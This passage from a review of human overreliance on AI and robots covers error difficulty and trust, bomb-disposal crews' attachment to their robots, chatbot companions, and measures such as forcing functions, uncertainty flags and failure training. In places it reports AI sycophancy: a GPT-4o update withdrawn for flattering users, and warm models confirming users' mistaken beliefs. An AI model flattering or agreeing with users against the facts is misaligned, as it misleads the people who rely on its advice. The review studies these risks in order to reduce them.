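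The difficulty of the tasks an AI gets wrong may affect people's reliance on it less than one would expect. People often think worse of a system that fails at something easy, and *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* tested whether they also use it less. 577 American adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward for each diagram it drew correctly.

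Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid 23 cents after seeing errors on easy diagrams and 25 after seeing errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more, so opinion and behaviour again diverged. These results give little support to the worry that a crew would switch off a good system because it made an easy mistake, such as miscounting runway lights.

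People also adjusted too little to the number of errors. Someone who expected the tool to repeat its record should have bid up to 45 cents after one error in ten and up to 25 cents after five. Bids fell by only 6 cents instead of 20, and people undervalued the good tool far more than the poor one. This is weak resolution in Lee and See's sense. The comparison is rough, because success also depended on participants' instructions to the tool, and cautious people may bid low whatever they expect.

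The participants in these experiments were students, crowdworkers and other volunteers, not professionals doing their own jobs, and the tests of warm models involved no users at all. The trial of doctors in Pakistan was closer to real work, but it did not vary ChatGPT's warmth, hedging or agreement. Professionals should catch more mistakes in their own field, but they may also state their views more firmly, which would give a sycophantic model more to agree with. Many, like the analysts and casualty doctors discussed earlier, also seldom get the feedback that Jones and colleagues found essential.

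### What developers ask of their models

Developers say they want their models to be both warm and candid. Ibrahim and colleagues note in their study of warmth that OpenAI's 2025 guidelines called for "empathetic" and "engaging" models, and that Anthropic wanted Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its guidelines, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

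In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to avoid flattery and to be tactful without being dishonest. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their interest, but may accept reliance they would endorse on reflection. That test is sensible for someone who wants code and doesn't want to learn programming. It is less suitable for a control room, where an operator might endorse handing over a tedious check but the people living near the plant would not.

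Such documents state what a company intends, but training can produce something else. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too sycophantic. Bo and colleagues report that the company traced the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Naveed and Fain's results suggest why such ratings are risky, since their participants rated the most accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction.

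### Would people tell a friendly machine more?

A friendly manner might also make work safer, because people may share well-founded doubts with a warm assistant that they would keep from a curt one. A junior nurse who is reluctant to wake a consultant at night may ask an assistant that never seems impatient. An operator who feels foolish about a vague worry may mention it to an assistant that sounds interested.

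The evidence for this is indirect. Naveed and Fain's participants found the most accurate assistant less respectful, and Kim and colleagues' participants were less willing to use a system that kept expressing uncertainty, so operators might consult a blunt or hesitant aid less often. But none of these experiments measured whether warmth led people to ask more questions or report more concerns. In the closest comparison, Bo and colleagues' study, students were just as willing to voice mistaken ideas to the chatbot that corrected them as to the one that agreed. However, they used each chatbot for only 10 to 15 minutes, and the researchers had urged them to share their ideas, so months of correction at work might have a different effect.

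The worries and half-formed guesses that a friendly assistant might draw out are close to the messages that Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models handled worst. Such a model is more likely to confirm an operator's mistaken suspicion. Drawing out suspicions therefore helps only if the assistant encourages operators to share them and still corrects the ones that are wrong. Bo and colleagues' better chatbot came close to this, with replies such as "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions".

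## Does attachment change decisions about risk?

An operator may grow very fond of a bomb-disposal robot, even though it can't flatter them or endorse a mistaken guess. This attachment could lead to two opposite mistakes. An operator who wants to protect the robot may keep it away from the danger it was built to face, so that a person has to go instead, which is a form of disuse. Or the operator may treat their fondness for the robot as a reason to think it works well, which leads to overtrust. People often discuss both as "bonding". Protectiveness matters mainly for robots, since chatbots aren't exposed to physical danger.

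### Bomb-disposal crews and their robots

For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the remote-controlled robots they used every day. All defined a robot as a tool or a machine, and several dismissed the idea of being attached to one. But many had named theirs. A sergeant Carpenter calls Brady had a robot named Elly and would coax it with "C'mon honey" while taking a bomb apart. Another crew, who often slept in their truck, named the robot in its aisle Danielle so that the youngest of them would have "a woman to cuddle with at night."

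Some thought of the robot as part of themselves. One called it "an extension of my hands", and others said they could recognise a colleague by the way a robot moved. When a bomb destroyed one man's robot, someone put up a sign at the base with his name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" The airman who told this story said crews felt a sense of loss over a robot, but nothing close to what they felt when a friend was wounded.

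Carpenter asked crews about decisions they made when a robot was in immediate danger, and concluded that, by their own account, the danger did not affect their decisions. Brady's answer was "yes and no". He would always risk a robot before a person, and the unit had spares. But each robot had its own quirks, and after four months with one he didn't want to learn another's.

There is good reason to believe these accounts, because if the robot fails or stays behind, somebody has to put on a bomb suit and walk to the device. The University of Washington Magazine notes that this is usually the team leader, not the robot's operator. An operator who spared the robot would therefore be endangering a colleague, and the crews described their colleagues as family, a much stronger attachment than any affection for the robot.

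Interviews can show what people feel and what rule they believe they follow. They are much less useful for detecting a half-minute hesitation, which an operator may not notice or remember. Bomb-disposal personnel also take pride in their professionalism, and few would want to admit that they had endangered a friend to protect a machine. After reading his transcript, one interviewee asked Carpenter to change "you always have problems with them" to "you can". If he was that careful about a mild complaint about equipment, others may have been careful about more embarrassing matters.

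The sample is also small. If one in ten operators had held a robot back out of affection, a random sample of 23 would have about a 9 per cent chance of including none of them. Carpenter's sample was not random, and she warns that her findings indicate relationships, not certainties.

Most of the crews' answers were about a stark choice between a robot and a person. Affection might influence closer decisions more, such as whether to drive the robot straight up to a package or spend ten minutes looking for a safer approach. Those minutes can be dangerous, because insurgents sometimes use a bomb to lure a crew within range of a sniper. Researchers could test this by using the robots' records to compare how quickly operators send a familiar robot and a new one into similar danger.

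Carpenter has made a stronger claim than her interviewees did. "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making," she told the University of Washington Magazine. That may be true, but in her dissertation she wrote that she had less information about whether social behaviour towards robots strongly influenced decisions, and she recommended further research.

### When protecting a robot makes sense

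A crew that visibly protects its robot may have reasons other than affection. *How humans bond with robot colleagues* (Gorvett, 2018) gives the price of a MARCbot, a small wheeled robot with a camera on a long neck, as about $19,000. Suppose that sending one to inspect a package carries a one-in-five chance of losing it, while a person who went instead would have a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, sending the robot costs $3,800 on average and sending the person costs $10,000, so the crew should send the robot.

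But suppose this is the crew's only robot, and that without it somebody would have to do the next ten jobs on foot. Losing it would cost $19,000 plus ten times $10,000, or $119,000, and a one-in-five chance of that is $23,800. On these invented figures, the crew should now spare the robot. An interviewee called Jed reasoned similarly after a bomb destroyed a robot. He was angry partly because he was now "one step closer to having to get out of the truck". He also called the robot a "poor little fella", so the same person can want to protect one out of both prudence and affection.

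The most dramatic stories of soldiers protecting robots are hard to assess because they have been retold several times. Vice repeats a LiveScience report that the defence analyst Peter Singer knew of troops who had risked their lives to save their robots. In *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*, Hoijtink and Tröstl retell a 2007 Washington Post story about a test in the Arizona desert. A mine-clearing robot modelled on a stick insect lost a leg with each mine it set off and kept going. When it was dragging itself along on its last leg, the colonel in charge stopped the test, calling it "inhumane". His pity changed a decision, but no person was in danger, and stopping meant losing only some test results.

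The colonel's reaction to an insect-like machine wasn't unusual. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), people watched videos of humans mistreating various robots. They felt most for the human-like ones, but many also felt sorry for a six-legged "spider" robot, and often remarked that their reaction was surprising or illogical. Recognising that a feeling is irrational evidently doesn't prevent it. But a study based on watching videos can't show whether people would act on that feeling at someone else's expense.

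### A robot with a back story

In *Band of brothers and bolts*, Wen, Stewart and colleagues (2018) built a game-like simulation called TEAMMATE, in which people carried out missions with a robot companion. Wen said in a later talk, *Band of Brothers…and Bolts*, that the researchers created empathy for the robot by giving it a back story. Throughout the game, they tracked players' decisions that could harm the robot, whereas earlier studies had usually measured empathy once, at the end.

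The University of South Australia (2019) reported that teams with the personified robot were 12 per cent less likely to put it at risk of destruction. These teams achieved about as much overall as the others, but only by working harder and taking more risks themselves. Mark Billinghurst, a co-author and a professor at the university, warned that hesitating to risk a robot could be dangerous for military personnel.

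This is the most direct evidence that attachment can lead people to take on a machine's risks, but it is limited. Wen and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. The university's announcement doesn't give the number of participants, and "12 per cent less likely" is ambiguous. If the other teams risked their robot on 50 of 100 occasions, the personified robot's teams could have done so on either 44 or 38.

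The personal risk was also simulated. Players who exposed themselves to save the robot could only lose a game, and people may be more willing to risk an imaginary life than their own or a colleague's. But a short back story probably creates a much weaker bond than months of shared danger. The effect in the field could therefore be smaller or larger than in the experiment. The teams achieved similar results, but this is only partly reassuring, because a crew already working at its limit can't make up for an idle robot by trying harder.

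A back story doesn't always have this effect. In *Feeling with a robot* (Schömbs, Klein and Roesler, 2023), 180 people did an online task with either a humanoid robot or an industrial robot arm. Half read a technical description of their robot. The others read about "Charlie", who liked helping people and had recently played board games with his robot friends. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition for the robot, write in its guestbook or leave. Neither the robot's appearance nor its story significantly affected their empathy or their choice. An exploratory analysis suggested that a person's own tendency to anthropomorphise mattered more, which might help explain why some bomb-disposal crews mourned their robots and others only swore at them.

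The earlier experiments that Schömbs and colleagues review also conflict. In one, people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans if the robot had been described in human terms. The robot's appearance made no difference. In another, people gave more money to repair a robot described technically than one described in human terms, perhaps because the human-like description obscured why the robot needed repair. When the researchers explained what the repair was for, the result reversed slightly. The sacrifice dilemma is the closest to bomb disposal, but it was hypothetical.

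People may also help a failing machine when they should question it. In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy*, Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić (2024) showed 220 online participants a robot that became steadily worse at a shopping task while telling a sad, funny or neutral story. The sad story made people more willing to help it. Helping a shopping robot is harmless, but in safety-critical work, an operator who keeps compensating for a failing robot may hide how badly it is working. People with more experience of robots were also more willing to help, so experience may not reduce this tendency.

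### Can affection replace evidence?

Psychologists distinguish affective trust, which rests on feelings, from cognitive trust, which rests on evidence of competence. In an article for CREST, a British centre for security research, Ella Glikson, a management researcher who studies trust in AI, explains that people who can't evaluate how well a system performs rely instead on how much they like it. More complex results are harder to evaluate, so feelings play a larger part.

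There is little reason to expect reliable machines to be more likeable than unreliable ones, because designers can make a system likeable without improving its performance. If 80 per cent of reliable machines and 80 per cent of unreliable machines are likeable, liking a machine is no evidence that it is reliable. Unreliable machines can even be more likeable. Gorvett describes an experiment in which people preferred robots that made mistakes, such as giving faulty instructions.

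Carpenter's interviews show that affection doesn't always have this effect. Her crews could be fond of their robots and still be deeply sceptical of them. A soldier named Aaron said that the most common feeling towards a robot was "anger and frustration", because robots lost contact with their operators and sometimes spun in circles for no apparent reason. Carpenter found that even crews who treated a robot socially didn't judge its abilities as they would a person's. They could watch it fail, so they didn't need to rely on their feelings to judge it. A doctor who never learns whether a diagnosis was right, or an analyst who can't check a source, is closer to the situation Glikson describes.

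When researchers have separated the two kinds of trust, beliefs about competence have better predicted what people do. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, an assistant argued against the experts' budget, and trust in its competence was the only kind of trust that predicted whether people sided with it. The relationship was modest and only just significant (p = 0.040). People who knew more about AI were also more likely to side with the assistant. But participants had only one conversation with the assistant, so they had little time to become attached to it.

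Research on clinicians has focused on cognitive trust. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked AI answers by how willing they were to rely on them. In 265 cases they preferred the visible reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, and in 57.7 per cent of those they also ranked its answer first. The researchers counted 49 cases of overreliance, in which physicians ranked a wrong answer from o3 first (a rate of 23.9 per cent), and only 5 of underreliance, in which they ranked a correct one lower. The study didn't measure whether physicians liked the system, so it can't show whether affection would have made overreliance more common.

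### Confiding in a chatbot

The clearest accounts of affection turning into trust come from people who use chatbots for company. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes "parasocial trust", in which users come to treat an AI companion's judgment and advice as reliable. Some became dependent on the companion's advice after it had repeatedly supported them. The theme of emotional dependence occurred together with harm to relationships 25 times, the third-highest count. One participant was sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be no one else.

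Even here, it is hard to tell whether affection or experience leads someone to rely on a chatbot. Another participant planned to return to the chatbot for support after receiving useful advice. That experience is some evidence that the chatbot is reliable, but it is weak evidence, because comforting advice can feel useful even when it is wrong.

Almost all the research on emotional dependence on chatbots is about consumers, and its findings can't be assumed to apply to staff at work. People choose a companion app themselves and tell it about their private lives, whereas an employer chooses a hospital's diagnostic aid or a plant's monitoring system, and staff use it for particular tasks, usually with colleagues nearby. The need for company seems to encourage people to anthropomorphise companion apps, but it is less relevant to checking a drug dose.

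But the boundary between the two may not last, because people now use the same language models as confidants and as work tools. A nurse might talk to a chatbot about a bad shift one evening and ask it about a drug interaction the next morning. Months of sympathetic conversation would give the nurse reasons to like the chatbot but little evidence about how accurate its drug advice is. Nobody has shown that such a nurse would check the answer less carefully. To find out, researchers could measure nurses' attachment to a chatbot, give them a mix of right and wrong advice from it, and test whether the more attached nurses were worse at telling which was which.

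### When a familiar system goes away

Vice reports that a soldier once came to a repair shop in tears with a wrecked robot and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. They assured him he would get a new robot, but he wanted the old one. Brady's remark about quirks suggests that such a preference can also have a practical reason. An operator who knows that one robot's controls are loose, or that its camera cuts out near a wall, can't apply that knowledge to a replacement, and will be worse at the job for a while even if the new machine is better.

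Attachment might make this period longer. Sangseok You, who studies teams that include robots, warns in Workplace Insight's *people work better with robots when they see them as teammates* that a team may feel a loss when a robot leaves, and that a strong bond with one robot may reduce performance with others. An operator might avoid using the new robot or compare it unfavourably with the old one. But grief over a machine is not always a problem. Gorvett reports that when the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation retired five mail robots after 25 years, the staff held a party with cake, balloons and a leaving card. There is no evidence that mail delivery got worse.

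Software creates the opposite danger, because a company can replace it without anyone noticing. The operator of a new robot can see that it is new and knows to be careful. But if a developer replaces the language model behind an assistant and keeps its name and voice, a user may carry over the affection and trust they developed while using the old model. The new model may be better on average but fail at something the old one did well. The user then needs to learn its limits again, but the familiar voice makes that seem unnecessary.

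Military researchers have begun to study whether a person's bond with a robot can survive a change in the robot's body. In a pilot study at the US Air Force Academy, *Rapport Building with Social Robots as a Method for Improving Mission Debriefing*, people built rapport with a social robot before a simulated mission. The researchers tested whether the robot needed the same body afterwards to maintain the connection, since the AI agent that briefs a crew may not be the one that debriefs it. They asked participants about connection, trust and liking. They treat a lasting connection as an advantage, which it may be for debriefing, because people may speak more freely to something familiar after a hard mission. But if the agent gives advice, a connection that transfers easily would be a warning sign, because the new agent may not be as reliable as the old one.

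### The case for bonding

Many people who work with robots think attachment is mostly good for the work. Crews may look after a machine better if they care about it. Wade, a soldier Carpenter interviewed, said he took care of his robot, Fido, as well as he did his team members, keeping it clean and its batteries charged. He also gave a practical reason. If something happened to the robot, "it was your turn" to walk up to the bomb. Carpenter's interviews can't show how much of the care came from affection and how much from fear of that walk, though the difference may not matter for maintenance.

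The jokes and names also helped crews cope. The soldier whose crew slept beside Danielle said that they named robots "to be funny and keep our morale up". After a bomb destroyed Danielle, they voted on names for its replacements, choosing from film stars and musicians. Hoijtink and Tröstl argue that affection for robots helps to make war bearable and therefore easier to wage, and they contrast it with the indifference that remote warfare encourages towards local people. They object to how high morale is used, which does not contradict the claim that bonding raises it.

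The best experimental support comes from You and Robert's *Emotional Attachment, Performance, and Viability in Teams Collaborating with Embodied Physical Action* (2018). They studied 57 teams of two people and two robots, and encouraged some of them to identify with their robots, their team or both. Both kinds of identification increased attachment to the robots. The more attached teams performed better and were more viable, meaning more likely to stay together. The World Economic Forum's *Work with a robot to create a stronger team, a study says* (2019) reports You's view that companies such as Amazon should therefore encourage employees to become attached to their robots.

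That recommendation goes well beyond the evidence. The teams' task was to move five water bottles from one place to another. The robots gave no advice that people could wrongly follow and faced no danger that people might want to protect them from, so neither of the mistakes that worry safety researchers could occur. The experiment also varied identification, not attachment itself, so the teams might have done better for another reason, such as enjoying the task more.

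In a later experiment by the same researchers, described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *It's complicated* (2022), 88 people worked in 44 teams of the same kind, again moving bottles. When people bonded more with a robot, teams tended to split into subgroups, and both teamwork and performance suffered. The two results are compatible if attachment helps when the whole team shares it but does harm when each person bonds separately with a robot. This matters in bomb disposal, where crew members are expected to challenge one another's plans before the team leader decides.

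Supporters of bonding also argue that people are more willing to use a protective machine if they like it. In research cited by You and Robert, people who were more attached to an avatar, a shopping website or an email program had a stronger intention to keep using it. But using these products doesn't put the products in danger. Affection for a bomb-disposal robot could make an operator both keener to work with it and more reluctant to risk it, and no experiment has shown which effect is stronger. Only the first effect applies to software that can't be harmed. Being keener to use the software helps if people are neglecting a good system, but is harmful if they already rely on it too much.

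People have named dangerous equipment for centuries. Gorvett traces the word "gun" to a mechanical crossbow at Windsor Castle called the Lady Gunnilda. Peter McClure, who studies names at the University of Nottingham, thinks people name huge, dangerous machines partly to feel some control over them. If he is right, a nickname may be a sign of wariness.

Search dogs are a closer comparison than crossbows. Handlers can be devoted to a dog and still know its weaknesses, partly because it has one main job and they can test it by hiding samples for it to find. A robot that only carries a camera and a claw is at least as easy to judge. A language model is much harder to judge because it needs a separate test for each kind of task.

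## Design and training measures

Suppose a hospital's AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Staff usually accept its advice at a glance and catch 20 per cent of the errors, so 40 get through. The hospital then tells them to spend 30 seconds comparing each recommendation with the patient's record. They now catch 60 per cent of the errors, so 20 get through. The checks take about 8.3 hours in total, or 25 minutes for each extra error caught.

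Whether the checks are worth the cost depends mainly on how much harm an error does. If staff time costs $100 an hour, the hospital pays about $42 to stop each error. If one undetected error in 1,000 kills a patient, and preventing a death is worth $10 million, each undetected error does $10,000 worth of harm on average, and the checks are well worth the cost. If the errors are wrong appointment times that patients will notice and correct, the checks probably aren't worth it.

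Checking has other drawbacks. A nurse who is reading records isn't watching patients, and a pilot may not have 30 seconds to check. People who check more also tend to reject more good advice. If staff rejected 2 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, they would lose 19 good ones while stopping 20 bad ones. Because delay is dangerous in sepsis, patients might be no better off.

These numbers are invented, but they allow a rough comparison of the measures that researchers, companies and regulators have proposed.

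### Removing names, faces and first-person speech

The easiest measure, which the FAA advises, is to make a system look and sound less like a person. Designers can drop the name, the face, the expressions of feeling and the word "I". Ibrahim and colleagues also list typing indicators and text that appears word by word, which make software look as if somebody is composing a reply. This approach assumes that seeming human is itself a cause of overtrust.

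Removing a single feature may not make a system seem less human. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Michelle Cohn and others in which a system that called itself "I" did not seem more human overall than one that called itself "the system". The pronoun had small effects on how accurate and risky people thought the system was, and these effects were sometimes in opposite directions. In another experiment, sympathetic language made a chatbot seem more human when it was labelled as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. Designers therefore can't assume that removing a feature reduces human-likeness by a fixed amount.

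Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment is still the best test of how removing humanlike features affects decisions. People deferred to the plain box about three percentage points less often than to the humanoid. If plain design reduced the hospital staff's acceptance of wrong advice by the same amount, they would catch one or two more of the 50 errors, or three to four at the upper end of the range consistent with the experiment's results.

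That is a small gain, but it takes no staff time. The main drawback is that human-like features can make a system easier and more comfortable to use. Freire and colleagues suggest dropping those that imply more than the system needs to work, and being stricter where the stakes are high. By that standard, designers should remove a cartoon face from a sepsis alarm but keep a tone of voice that shows the operator which answers are doubtful.

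The gain may be larger with language models, because training a model to be warm can make its answers worse. A hospital that chose a less warm model might have fewer than 50 errors to catch.

Some proposals keep the human-like features but remind people that they are using an AI. The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests a short briefing before first use, regular prompts to adjust the chatbot's personality, and moments when the chatbot drops its role and says it is an AI. Such reminders may help someone who has fallen in love with a companion app, but they are much less useful to a nurse, who already knows that the hospital's software isn't a person and needs to know which recommendations are wrong.

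### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who blame automation itself want to interrupt the habit of accepting advice. They use cognitive forcing functions, which make a person stop and think before going on. Medicine and aviation used them long before AI, in checklists and in the rule that a doctor should name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known test with AI, analysed the choices of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals online. They had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right about the ingredient three times in four. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others chose first and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a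 button. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| Group | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |

The forcing designs undid a little under half of the damage done by wrong advice. But people were right no more often overall, which implies that their accuracy on questions where the AI was right fell from about 72 to about 67 per cent. They became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad (d′ in signal detection theory rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5), but also less willing to accept either. That trade-off is worthwhile where wrong advice can kill, but not where rejecting good advice is as harmful as accepting bad advice.

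The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than simply waiting. People also found these designs more complex to use.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The designs worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who probably need them most.

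Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing questions on a system closer to modern AI. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. People who questioned assumptions missed fewer errors than people who imagined changes, but no group did significantly better than the one with no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group with no questions, the reverse of the simple averages. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, so a label may have been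 swapped.

The drone experiment exposed a more basic weakness in deciding first. Every participant chose an answer before hearing the robot's assessment, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. An operator who believes the machine is better at the job has good reason to defer to it, even after deciding first. The procedure helps people who have useful knowledge of their own but might not otherwise use it, such as a nurse who hasn't yet looked for a catheter.

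Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can take a lot of time, because the person has to do the whole task. If a diagnosis takes five minutes, 1,000 of them take 83 hours, and the system may not save the hospital enough time to justify buying it. Checking the AI's answer is faster if the system makes it easy to verify. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

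With a chatbot, there may be no single moment at which to decide. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation can influence people gradually, through how it frames a question as well as through its final recommendation. An operator can still write down a diagnosis before opening the chat. It would be wise to keep that diagnosis out of the chat, because a sycophantic model is more likely to agree with a view the operator has shared.

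### Showing how doubtful each recommendation is

If a system marks its doubtful answers, people can concentrate their checking on those. For example, SAP's accounting software matches incoming payments to invoices, and accountants check only the matches that fall below a set level of confidence.

This measure comes from the argument for better signals, and it works equally well with a human-like voice or a plain number. It depends on how accurately the system can flag recommendations that are likely to be wrong. Suppose the hospital's system marks 200 of its 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and staff spend 30 seconds on each and glance at the rest. The 200 might include 40 of the 50 errors if the marks are good, but only about 10 if they are no better than chance.

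| What staff check | Time | Errors that get through | Time per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a glance | – | 40 | – |
| All 1,000 | 8.3 hours | 20 | 25 minutes |
| 200 with good marks | 1.7 hours | 24 | about 6 minutes |
| 200 with worthless marks | 1.7 hours | 36 | 25 minutes |

With good marks, staff can get most of the benefit of checking everything in a fifth of the time. If the marks are worthless, using them is no more efficient than checking at random, and it can be worse if staff conclude that unmarked recommendations are safe and stop even glancing at them. In that case 44 errors get through, more than before the hospital made any changes.

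The students in the periscope experiment made very good use of a perfect signal, but Buçinca and colleagues found no such benefit from a more ordinary display. Participants who saw a message such as "The AI is 60% confident in its suggestion" whenever the AI was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

Uncertainty is harder to measure in a language model than in a conventional classifier. A classifier chooses among a fixed set of answers and gives each a score, which engineers can compare with how often that answer turns out to be right. A language model can word the same answer in many ways and can be partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that look promising, such as asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, but they conclude that its uncertainty is still difficult to compute reliably. Freire and colleagues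 warn that a model's stated confidence isn't a calibrated estimate, and that a citation beside a claim doesn't prove the claim came from that source.

*Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit*, a case study of a product for therapists, warns that clinicians may rely too much on a system, especially when it shows confidence scores. Before a hospital displays such scores, it should check them against results from its own patients. About nine in ten recommendations marked "90 per cent confident" should prove correct.

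### Systems that watch for overtrust

A machine could also monitor its user and intervene when the user seems too trusting. Holbrook, Wagner and colleagues propose this in *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025), which draws on Holbrook's drone experiments. They argue that people overtrust AI so readily that a system meant to serve human goals will often need to estimate and counteract this tendency. They suggest ways to do this but don't test a working system.

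*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested assistants that adapt to the user's level of trust. It found that people's expectations of an AI's helpfulness predicted how they would respond to its next piece of advice, and that both very high and very low trust led to poor decisions. The assistants therefore intervened only at those extremes, showing users with very low trust reasons to accept the advice and users with very high trust reasons why it might be wrong. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent among members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Forced pauses at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance.

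Some assistants have measured users' trust by asking about it repeatedly. A surgeon or pilot can't answer a questionnaire every few minutes, and the trust people report often doesn't match how they behave. A system could infer overtrust from behaviour instead. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording whether people open sources and ask follow-up questions. Accepting many recommendations in a row is another sign. If advice is right 95 per cent of the time, there is only a 0.6 per cent chance that 100 recommendations in a row are all correct, so someone who has accepted 100 in a row has almost certainly accepted a wrong one.

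Some cars use cameras to check whether drivers are watching the road while the car steers itself. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) cite this example in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* and argue that armed forces should monitor operators as well as the AI. The cameras detect inattention whatever its cause, so they would be useful even if human-likeness did not contribute to it.

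An assistant that adjusts its users' trust could also do harm. It may warn a user who is right to trust it, and a user who gets many such warnings will learn to ignore them, as nurses do with false sepsis alarms. The same technique can also raise low trust, so a manufacturer could use it to make users trust a product they should distrust.

### Practising with failures

Results from the students Skitka tested and the doctors in Pakistan suggest that warning people that a machine can fail does little good. Failure training goes further by having people experience wrong advice before mistakes have real consequences.

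Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) tested whether experiencing an aid's failures during training makes people check it more carefully. They trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid might fail. The researchers recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis people looked up before accepting it. Those who had experienced failures checked significantly more, though still not everything they should have. People who later followed a false diagnosis had tended to check very little. With so few participants, the experiment is better evidence about checking than about whether the training prevents accidents.

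People may learn to watch only for the kind of failure they have experienced. In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. The automation worked perfectly for one group, misdiagnosed faults for another, and failed to detect them for a third. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. The group that had trained with missed faults was very prone to accept wrong diagnoses, presumably because they had learned to expect missed faults but to trust any diagnosis the automation gave. The differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the test.

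A training programme should include false alarms, missed problems and wrong diagnoses, and people should repeat it. Twelve simulated cases at five minutes each would take an hour, which is little time compared with checking everything. Making the frequency of failures realistic is harder. An operator who sees four failures in 12 cases during training and then one in 20,000 at work will soon learn that the training was unrealistic.

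Organisations often do the opposite of failure training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues made the system's first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Hospital staff get much the same preparation when a salesperson demonstrates a product on ten easy cases.

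### Teaching where a system fails

Teaching staff where the machine tends to make errors can direct their attention as a doubt signal does, without requiring the machine to estimate its own uncertainty. Suppose that 30 of the hospital's 50 errors concern dialysis patients, who account for 40 of the 1,000 recommendations. Staff who know this can spend 30 seconds on each of those 40. That takes 20 minutes and catches 12 more errors than before, at less than two minutes per additional error. On these figures, no other measure is as efficient, but this one works only if errors cluster and somebody has found out where.

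*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of software that outlines tumours and plans treatment, recommends this kind of training on how reliable a system is in specific situations. It also recommends showing uncertainty and stressing that the clinician remains accountable. The review cites a study in which clinicians abandoned their correct decisions to follow a computer's wrong advice in 6 per cent of cases.

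Knowing a system's weak points isn't enough if people have to remember them while busy. The periscope students all knew that their aid failed in fog, but most used this knowledge poorly unless the aid gave a spoken reminder. People also need to see results. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, a bad record counted against the language model only when people learned the correct answers. A hospital could tell staff each week which AI recommendations turned out to be wrong.

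Explaining how a system works may not reduce anthropomorphism or attachment. Freire and colleagues describe week-long workshops in which school pupils learned to program Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Afterwards, the pupils thought it was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they did not see it as significantly less human-like. A technical course could also leave operators more impressed with a machine without improving their understanding of its failures.

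Teaching people where a system fails is compatible with all three views of overreliance. But such lessons go out of date, because a new model behind the same assistant may have different weak points, which the hospital then has to find.

### Keeping up manual skills

Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they don't use, and the traditional remedy is regular practice without automation. The FAA, for example, encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable.

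Practice may need to cover mental tasks more than manual control. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots, even those who said they seldom practised, could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds tended to wander while the automation was flying did worse at these mental tasks.

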